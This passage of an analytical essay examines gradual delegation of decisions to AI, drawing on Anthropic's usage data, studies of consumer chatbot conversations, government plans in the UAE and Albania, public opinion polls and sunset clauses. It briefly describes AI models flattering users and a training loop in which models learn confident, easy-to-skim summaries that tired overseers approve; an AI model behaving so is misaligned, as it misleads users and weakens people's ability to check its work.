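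Even so, the interruption rate can't settle the question. Suppose Claude goes wrong in 6 percent of new users' turns, and they stop it in 5 percent. Experienced users give it harder work, so it goes wrong in 15 percent of their turns, and they stop it in 9 percent. They interrupt nearly twice as often as new users but miss six errors per hundred turns instead of one. These error rates are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying corrections or missing context in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent Claude was slow or doing too much.

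The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, in which case part of the rise reflects who kept using the tool.

Better technology seems to explain only part of the growth. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This increase was smooth, whereas new models alone should have caused a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that users were gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

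Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other businesses had built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows, so people may check least where mistakes are hardest to spot. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement when there was none.

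Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the risk grows with the number of actions. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one is. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which means many agents will take none and a few will take a lot. Reversible actions can also add up to something irreversible. A programmer can undo any one edit, but after thousands of edits they may not understand the program well enough to know which ones to undo.

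Some of the oversight comes from Claude itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they can't catch mistakes that Claude doesn't recognise. Similarly, if a benefits office had caseworkers read only the claims its AI marked as doubtful, they would miss any mistakes in the rest.

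In one respect these programmers are the best case for step-by-step consent, because they can see what the tool does, suffer many of its mistakes themselves, and can turn approval back on at any moment. But the logs don't show whether they foresaw how much they would come to delegate. Someone who planned from the first day to stop checking leaves the same log as someone who would have been shocked by the idea. Anthropic could find out by asking new users how much they expect to delegate in six months and then comparing their answers with what they do.

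### Conversations people liked and sometimes regretted

Outside programming, people delegate more personal things. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that more people were trusting Claude with entire tasks, based on Anthropic's usage data up to August 2025. A year later, Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reported on research into roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half of them, people had delegated something consequential.

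In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues looked for cases where delegation to AI goes badly. Two of the four had also written *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit. The team used software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, so that nobody had to read users' messages without permission. They searched for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, and for those in which a user handed over moral judgements or handed over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. They measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

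Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Because so many people use chatbots, even a rare problem affects a lot of them.

In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner or prospect, sent its words with little or no change, and came back for the next message. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Users freely took each small step, but some who sent messages drafted by AI regretted it, and a recurring remark was "it wasn't me". The recipients had no say and presumably thought they were getting to know a person.

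Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had submitted feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or people may have come to trust AI with more sensitive matters, so the trend is weaker evidence than the overall rates.

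Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that people like things in the moment that are bad for them later or, as the study also suggests, that many people have a lasting wish to defer. If the second explanation is right, their deference may be valid consent. The study doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself. Nor does it treat losing a skill as harmful if people no longer need that skill to live by their own values, as with navigating by the stars. But a thumbs-up records approval at that moment, and the regrets show that people can judge the same conversation differently later.

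The ratings can also affect other people, because AI companies use human feedback to train their models. Someone who rewards a flattering answer makes flattery slightly more likely for everyone. Users are judging a single answer, but their ratings help decide how the model will answer others, much as travellers who were each choosing how to make one trip let the railway to Ithaca close.

### How companies hand over work

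Companies seem to delegate for much the same reasons as the managers in the imagined benefits office. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on three years of interviews and workshops at more than fifty companies, in industries from healthcare to retail. Many used AI to clear annoying bottlenecks that kept workers from the parts of their jobs they valued most. They also used it to combine what several kinds of expert might say, so that one person could take on a project alone. A worker could easily welcome either change, but the second also gives the company less reason to consult the other experts, who may not have been part of the decision.

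Executives don't always have a plan for what follows when their companies adopt AI agents. A survey of more than 2,100 executives found that companies were adopting agents faster than they had adopted earlier kinds of AI, and faster than most leaders could adapt, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Adoption Is Outpacing Corporate Redesign, MIT SMR–BCG Study Finds*.

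Anthropic has published unusually specific figures on its own use of AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported one of them in June 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much of the decision-making people have handed over, because a person can leave the typing to a machine and still decide what to build, just as an official who dictates a letter still decides what it says.

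Control depends more on who makes decisions of that kind. To test how well Claude could make them, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the one a human researcher had chosen. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. As Claude's suggestions improve, a researcher has less reason to overrule any particular one. But a research programme consists largely of such choices, so whoever makes most of them largely decides where the research goes.

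The benefits so far are smaller than AI's share of the code might suggest. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described a report in which the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's staff probably understand what they are delegating better than almost any other workforce, and the company measures and publishes how much of its code Claude writes. It therefore can't say it didn't know, as the head of claims might. But a company can know how far delegation has gone without having agreed where it should stop. And if AI that largely develops its successors turns out to be dangerous, most of the people at risk will never have worked at Anthropic.

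### The Emirates: announcing the destination

Hardly any organisations say at the start how much they eventually mean to hand over to AI, but the United Arab Emirates did. In April 2026 its prime minister announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the plan will lower costs and speed up services.

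This counts in the plan's favour for anyone who objects that people never see where the steps lead. But a target of half specifies only an amount, which leaves most of the end state open. A department could count a service as transformed whether AI schedules its appointments or decides who gets a permit. A government could meet the target while humans still decide every appeal, or miss it after automating all the appeals and little else.

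The plan also gives officials a reason to hurry, because for two years the government will assess ministers and heads of departments partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards. Under the same plan, the rollout will proceed in phases, based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. A minister who paused because of a serious problem would be following the phased approach but would be rated lower for speed. Lindblom's case for small steps depends on officials being willing to report when a step goes badly, but this arrangement rewards them for moving quickly.

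Departments have moved quickly. The Dubai Media Office later said that the cabinet had approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reports that 50 federal bodies each received a 90-day window, and that some government bodies are now aiming well beyond half. So even an announced target can change after work towards it has begun.

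Openness helps give people the information they need to consent, but they also need a way to refuse. The country's Federal National Council can advise the government but not stop it, and most residents are foreign nationals without a vote. Unlike Hume's sleeping passenger, they can leave, though many would have to give up their jobs.

### Albania: a minister before there was a job

Albania did the reverse, giving an AI system a senior title before it had much to do. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister" and put it in charge of overseeing public contracts, which he said would become "100 percent free from corruption", the Tirana Times (2025) reported. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella. DW later found that Diella was still giving simple answers to visitors to the website.

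In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported accusations that senior officials at the agency that built Diella had rigged tenders and taken bribes. Prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but not indicted them. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and the government had not yet fully explained how it would oversee any tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still going on when Diella completed its first year.

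In a November speech, published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new purchasing system was only about to begin. He said Diella would oversee the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids, while people would continue to make the decisions. He also promised that losing bidders could check the whole process by hand, and that a second avatar called Gjoni would soon join Diella, as Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reported.

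This plan is more modest than the title of minister suggested. There is no sign that Diella ever awarded a contract, though, so the plan shouldn't be called a reversal. The case mainly shows that a government's announcements aren't a reliable record of what it has delegated. The promise that humans will make the decisions also needs checking. If Diella's evaluation already ranks the bids, the official who decides may have little left to do except sign, like a caseworker at the second step of the benefits office. The government could show otherwise by publishing how often officials choose a bid that Diella didn't rank first.

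### Losing the skill to supervise

Both governments say that people will remain important. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), examines whether those people can still supervise after years of working with AI. The paper summarises its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in. Some argue that AI agents make this worse because they produce plans and results faster than anyone can read them and keep requesting permission. People get tired and approve without looking. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the knowledge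 they would need to check its work.

A loop may then form, even if no developer intends it. If a developer treats users' approval as a sign of success and trains the next system on it, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The new system will produce more of them, and its users will check even less.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Research on older automation is extensive, but much of what the paper cites on AI agents is recent and includes users' own accounts. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't show that an experienced caseworker forgets how to judge a claim. The loop is a plausible prediction. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more is evidence against it, at least for programmers in their first few months, though lost skills might take longer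 than that to show.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions that is already under way. The difference is real, but people have learned to supervise fast, complicated machines before, usually with a lot of training.

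Several of the paper's remedies would also produce the missing evidence. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its staff catch, which would show whether experienced users oversee better or worse than new ones. It could check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It could also have people record their own decision before seeing the AI's, as with the random sample of claims in the benefits office. The paper warns that such close monitoring is surveillance that managers could misuse, and that people tend to dislike systems designed to stop them over-relying on AI.

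### Taking a task back

Some organisations have reversed course. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The employees' union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and dropped the cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

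Neither company fully reversed its delegation to AI. Klarna's assistant continued to handle most conversations, and the bank reversed its decision about the staff but not its decision to use AI. Reversing was also easier for both companies than it would be for the benefits office. The bank acted within weeks, while its employees were still there, and Klarna needed people for work that many applicants could learn fairly quickly. Michigan could stop its fraud system from making accusations, but it spent years dealing with the harm to people the system had already accused.

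These cases can't show how often organisations succeed in taking a task back. A company that tries and fails has no reason to announce it, and one that never tries leaves no record of whether it could have. Customers' ability to complain loudly or take their business elsewhere also made a difference, whereas claimants can only complain.

An office could run a drill, in which staff do the work without AI for a week, to find out before a crisis whether it can reverse a delegation. If the imagined office receives 1,000 claims a day and its remaining caseworkers can decide only 300, it would fall behind by 3,500 claims in a five-day week. The legislature would then know, before voting on the next step, roughly how many people it would have to hire to undo the last one.

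## Surveys of what people accept from AI, in single uses and overall

A drill can show whether a legislature could go back to human caseworkers, but polls are a better guide to whether the public would want that. Many people tell pollsters that they use AI or welcome a particular use of it, and many also say that they want AI to develop more slowly or stay under human control. If these answers come from two separate polls, they can't show that people accept individual uses of AI but reject where it is heading overall, because the two groups may not be the same people.

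### Asking the same people about both

If one survey asks everybody both questions, simple arithmetic gives a minimum for the overlap. When a percent of people give one answer and b percent give another, the share who give both is at least

a + b − 100

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults what role AI should play in various parts of life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 percent would give AI at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims and 60 percent would give it no role in deciding how to govern the country, so at least 30 percent gave both answers. The survey also found that 73 percent would let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks and 61 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, so at least 34 percent said both.

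These answers are consistent, because people can welcome a program that flags suspicious claims without wanting AI to govern the country. But Pew didn't ask what they would think if hundreds of such programs together did much of the governing.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 percent chose having AI help them understand the issues while they decided. Only 3.7 percent chose having AI decide for them, though others might have tolerated it. But 65.8 percent said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people.

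In the same survey, 33 percent would rather have AI apply existing rules quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person. Since 33 and 65.8 add up to less than 100, it is possible that nobody gave both answers, so the two figures are not evidence that people contradict themselves by letting AI apply the rules but not write them.

Although 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, hardly any of them can have picked AI as their preferred decision-maker. Many people apparently think that deciding well isn't enough to give someone the right to decide. They might not accept the legislature's reason for letting AI decide every claim in the imagined benefits office, which was that it made fewer errors than the staff.

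Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In the poll, 67 percent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop "superhuman" AI. But 64 percent thought that it should never be developed, or should be developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, so at least 31 percent must have given both answers.

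Wanting the benefits is consistent with insisting on safety first, so this isn't a case of accepting every part and rejecting the whole either. The pollsters also told respondents beforehand that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

### Help, but not the final decision

Whether people accept a single use of AI depends heavily on the task. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 people in the United States about a range of tasks. For health advice, 30 percent had used AI, 22 percent would consider it and 42 percent would not. A larger share, 52 percent, would not have AI write an email to someone. The seriousness of a task is therefore not the only thing that matters, and some people may feel that an email should come from the person who signs it.

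Acceptance drops sharply when AI would decide alone. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans to suppose that AI had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 percent wanted both AI and a human to read the scans, and 3 percent wanted AI alone.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar pattern among 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Although 72 percent had used a major AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, 45 to 54 percent didn't want AI involved at all. Only 34 percent would let it assist with hiring, and 26 percent with parole.

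*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people consistently saw fully automated decisions by public authorities as illegitimate but thought better of AI that supported human officials. In early 2026, 24 percent of 1,330 American adults thought AI would make government services more effective over the next ten years and 31 percent thought the opposite, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

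There is less evidence about letting AI run a business. The Future of Life Institute's poll included managing corporate strategy in its description of "expert-level" AI, along with medicine, law and research. Of the respondents, 56 percent either opposed ever developing such AI or wanted proof of safety first. They were judging all these abilities together, so their answers don't show what they think of an AI chief executive.

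If opinion about the six-step office followed this pattern, most people would accept AI that drafts letters and perhaps AI that recommends decisions, but they would object when it began deciding every claim. They would be rejecting several of the steps, rather than accepting each one and rejecting only the result. The office would have reached its end state only because nobody had asked them.

However, an office can move from using AI to help with decisions to letting it make them, with no visible change. The 81 percent who wanted a human to read scans alongside AI presumably imagined someone who would examine them. If the radiologist starts signing whatever the AI finds, the arrangement still fits their survey answer but no longer fits what they had in mind.

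### What people say about the whole

Opinion about the general direction of AI is mostly wary. In September 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64 percent of 2,140 US adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

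In the same month, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about "superintelligent" AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

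When polls let people choose between stopping AI development and slowing it down, most don't choose to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. Many people may accept a future with far more AI but want more time to prepare for it, and these polls don't show that most would refuse it.

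People also seem to be aware of where AI may lead. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent of US adults thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies were trying to gain more power for themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67 percent expected superhuman AI to be developed, although nearly as many opposed developing it under current conditions.

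Someone who uses a chatbot while expecting the AI industry to turn out badly has less control over the outcome than Quinn's self-torturer. He knows where the dial leads and could stop turning it, whereas a person who gives up a chatbot has almost no effect on what the companies build. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers survey, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", and 31 percent of the survey's employed respondents said their job required them to use it. People's use of AI is therefore poor evidence that they approve of where it is going.

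### Wording, experience and country

Small differences in wording can affect answers as much as whether a question asks about single uses of AI or AI overall. Pew found that 60 percent of Americans wanted AI to have no role in governing. Yet *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent approved of giving AI 25 percent of the weight in political decisions and politicians the other 75 percent. The two surveys had different samples, which may explain some of the gap. But "25 percent" also sounds modest and implies that politicians would keep the larger share, while people asked about "a role in governing the country" are left to imagine the worst.

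In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI, including whether humans might lose control of it, before and after they read articles about it. Among the 718 people who read neutral articles, language that made AI sound human had little or no effect. But another 97 people, who read articles about the dangers of AI, changed their views substantially after a single sitting, so many people's opinions about the future of AI are probably not very settled.

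People who use AI more tend to like it more. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, and 29 percent expected it to be bad. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected a good effect and 54 percent a bad one. People who already like AI are also more likely to use it, so the difference doesn't show that experience wins people over.

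Trends over time suggest that experience alone doesn't make a population more accepting of AI. Gallup found in 2026 that familiarity with AI and negative views of it had risen together. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 47 percent thought it did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a similar number in the summer of 2023. Across seven kinds of decision, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share preferring that only humans decide rose from 18 to 26 percent.

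This is evidence against the simple account that people get used to each step and stop minding. But the trend among people affected by a particular system may differ from the national one. Claimants could grow used to an automated office even as the public grew more worried about AI.

Most of these figures are American, and opinion elsewhere may differ. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study in Thailand in which people's trust in government AI depended largely on how much they trusted the government. The same software could therefore be acceptable in a government office in one country and not in another.

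### Why an opinion isn't consent

Telling a pollster that AI may search benefit claims for fraud doesn't give anyone permission to do it. No office needs the answer before it acts, so the person answering has no reason to think hard about it. Many who approve will never claim benefits themselves, and they can't waive what an office owes to the people who do.

People may also know less about AI than their confident answers suggest. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when they judged whether 12 statements about it were accurate, they got 49 percent right on average, about what they would get by guessing. They might know whether they want to be able to speak to a person, but they are less likely to have worked out how a dozen separate uses of AI would affect their ability to do so.

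Opposition in a poll doesn't show that anyone imposed the outcome either. The superintelligence that voters rejected doesn't exist yet, so it can't have been forced on them. People may also dislike a policy and still vote for the party that supports it, because they care more about taxes or healthcare. Such a policy can have collective consent even if most people would rather not have it. But this holds only if voters have a way to act on their objection, and AP-NORC found that 39 percent of Americans trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

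Elections occasionally test opinions about AI more directly. An "AI Mayor" ran for office more than once in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, and received only 516 votes in 2022, fewer than before. Voters had the power to decide and rejected it, though they were also choosing among human candidates and may have thought the AI's candidacy was a stunt.

### A survey that would test the question

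The surveys so far mostly compare a specific use of AI with something vague or frightening, such as losing control. A better survey would describe the combined uses as plainly as it describes each one. For example, a survey about a benefits office might find that 60 percent of respondents accept AI deciding claims if humans hear the appeals, and 55 percent accept AI hearing appeals if humans decide the claims, but only 15 percent accept AI doing both.

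These totals suggest a large gap but don't prove there is one. The share of people who accept both changes when asked about each separately could be anywhere from 15 to 55 percent. If it is 15 percent, they may be exactly the people who accept both together. If it is 55 percent, at least 40 percent of the sample accept each change but refuse the combination. To measure the gap, the pollster has to count the individuals who answer this way.

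The full survey would cover all six steps. Baumann and colleagues offer a useful scale for the answers, ranging from decisions by humans alone, to human decisions with AI's help, to AI decisions that a human can overrule, to decisions by AI alone. A random half of the respondents would judge the steps before the finished office, and the other half would judge the finished office first, to test whether the order changes the answers.

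Most importantly, the pollster would then show people any mismatch between their answers and let them change either answer. People who then reject some of the steps hadn't accepted what the steps would produce, while people who then accept the finished office may have disliked it at first only because it was unfamiliar. Some will change nothing, and they can still be consistent, because they may accept each step only as long as the others don't happen.

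Some mismatches will be noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their answers to the same questions correlated at between 0.55 and 0.66. On a yes-or-no question with half the people saying yes each time, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that one person in five had switched sides:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

The survey should therefore ask some people the same question twice, to measure how often their answers differ when nothing has changed. It should also include enough benefit claimants to report their answers separately. Some respondents could discuss the office with each other before answering, since considered opinions show what people would agree to better than quick ones do.

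If many people still accepted every step but rejected the office those steps produced, officials could no longer cite approval of the steps as approval of the whole. If hardly anyone did, it would be harder to argue that step-by-step delegation leads to an outcome people would have refused. The best time for the first survey is before the first step, because a survey begun ten years later might find people content but couldn't show whether they would have agreed at the start.

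## Limits set in advance: entrenched rules and sunset clauses

A survey taken before the first step would record what people wanted, but nobody would have to respect it ten years later. Similarly, nothing forces Quinn's self-torturer to keep to the stopping point he picks at the start. A legislature that expects to be tempted to abandon its plan can make that harder. It can entrench a limit, making it harder to change than an ordinary law, or give each delegation an expiry date.

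### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses restricts his later choices because he expects to choose badly, and the crew respect his wishes by leaving him tied up.

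Many writers have described constitutions in the same way. Elster's later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), quotes Spinoza's remark that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. Legislators might foresee that a backlog at the imagined benefits office will one day make automated appeals very tempting, and forbid them while nobody is in a hurry.

By 2000, however, Elster had come to doubt that societies bind themselves as Ulysses did. In the book's preface, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Ulysses himself constrained others as well as himself, since he put wax in his rowers' ears.

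A legislature that bans automated appeals also binds other people, including later legislators and claimants who would prefer a quick answer. A party about to lose an election could entrench its own policy and present this as prudence. Hungary's new limit on prime ministers' terms, which shuts out Orbán, also fits Seip's remark.

Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one begging them to untie him. They can trust the earlier one because they know what the song does. It is harder to tell with AI. If voters fifteen years from now want AI to decide appeals, they may have grown impatient, or they may have learned that it judges appeals better than people did. Legislators who wrote the ban before such a system existed couldn't know which of these would be the reason.

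### Why later voters should be free to decide

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a government can rest on the consent of the governed if a constitutional convention pre-empts the consent of everyone who comes later. Holmes's answer, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the voting rules were easy to change, the losers of each vote would reopen them instead of accepting the result. So entrenching these rules restricts later voters but also lets them act as a group.

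The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998) is the best-known attack on the comparison with Ulysses, thinks Holmes is no longer talking about precommitment. Precommitment rules out particular decisions, which choosing a procedure doesn't do. Ulysses could rule out a decision because he was sane when he gave the order and knew he wouldn't be when he heard the song. But citizens who disagree in good faith about rights are not mad, and a later majority is no less sane than an earlier one, so an entrenched limit simply lets the earlier majority defeat the later one.

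Waldron adds that the crew had exact orders, while judges who apply an abstract principle must decide for themselves what it forbids. Societies sometimes panic, but he thinks a compulsory delay would usually be enough to deal with that, and would leave the majority in charge.

Much of this applies to AI. People disagree in good faith about how much a human hearing is worth, and a permanent ban would overrule those claimants who would gladly give one up to get their money sooner.

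Kis replies that Waldron's reasons for calling judicial limits undemocratic would also count against parliaments, which Waldron defends. Elected representatives, too, make decisions that many citizens oppose, and they don't take exact orders from voters. Kis argues that even perfectly sane people can have a reason to bind themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce good decisions. This is plausible, although people also disagree about which procedures those are.

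For delegation, a more direct reply starts from Waldron's own claim, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, that taking part in making the laws is the "right of rights" and that there can be no democracy unless people have and use it. A ban on automated appeals would take the choice between automated and human appeals away from future voters, whereas a duty to remain able to return to human appeals within a year would leave it to them. Without some such duty, they may have no choice left to make. Waldron could still object to judges enforcing the duty, and it would commit future budgets to paying for staff. But voters could end that expense whenever they wanted, while they couldn't quickly get the staff back once they had lost them.

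### What entrenchment and expiry do

A legislature can entrench a limit by requiring a supermajority to change it, putting it in the constitution, or signing a treaty. Amending the US Constitution, for example, takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Any 13 states can therefore block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5 percent of the population.

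Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. The original US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. Americans added a ban on alcohol to the Constitution in 1919 and took until 1933 to remove it. Entrenched rules about AI are especially likely to be mistaken because the technology may have changed completely by the time they matter.

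A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Suppose one chamber of a legislature wants AI to keep deciding claims, the other wants it to stop, and neither will give way. The AI would continue under an ordinary law, but would stop on the expiry date under a law with a sunset clause. Supporters of the delegation therefore have to assemble a majority to keep it, instead of opponents having to assemble one to end it.

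| Situation | Entrenched limit on AI | Expiry date on a delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can't agree on anything | The limit stays | The delegation ends |
| AI turns out much better than expected | Useful delegation has to wait for a large majority | A simple majority can renew it |
| A backlog makes more delegation tempting | A simple majority can't give in | A simple majority can give in, but only for a few years at a time |
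| A harm takes ten years to appear | The limit holds in the meantime | Legislators may renew several times before they find out |
| Nobody can do the work by hand any more | The limit helps only if it came earlier | Legislators have little choice but to renew |

The two tools would also have affected the legislature of enthusiasts, moderates and sceptics differently. Its votes for partial and then full delegation both passed by two to one, so a two-thirds requirement would have stopped neither. A three-quarters requirement would have stopped both, even though most members preferred partial delegation to none.

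If full delegation had an expiry date, the legislature would have to choose directly between full delegation and none at renewal, a choice it had not faced before. Moderates and sceptics would let full delegation lapse. But enthusiasts and moderates could then vote for partial delegation again, and the cycle could restart. An expiry date would therefore let this legislature reverse full delegation, but would not give it a stable outcome. To keep partial delegation, it would also need an entrenched ban on going further.

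A protection with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Expiry dates should therefore apply to the permission to use AI, not to the safeguards, if the aim is to keep delegation under control.

### How often legislators renew

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave American investigators broad surveillance powers. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two covered access to business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress extended them nine times, counting stopgaps of a few weeks.

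For much of that time, many legislators didn't know what they were renewing. From 2006 the government used the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Two years later, Congress let the provisions lapse briefly, then renewed them without the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 after politicians failed to agree on a new version, although investigators could still use them in cases already open. The expiry dates eventually made a difference, but it took more than 18 years for one of them to end a power.

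Texas has a much longer record of decisions. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a state agency ceases to exist on a date set by law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The system now covers 134 agencies and other bodies. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7 percent of those reviewed, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. About 84 percent of reviews ended with neither result.

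If an agency has a 7 percent chance of outright abolition at each review, and the reviews are independent, its chance of surviving four of them is

0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75

Four reviews usually take 48 years. The true risk is a little higher for most agencies, because the count includes a few, such as river authorities, that the process can't abolish.

Agencies that survive a review can still be changed by it. Since 2001, 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. But an agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it, and gave the lottery to another department. An office could similarly let its permission for one AI system lapse and buy the same service under another name.

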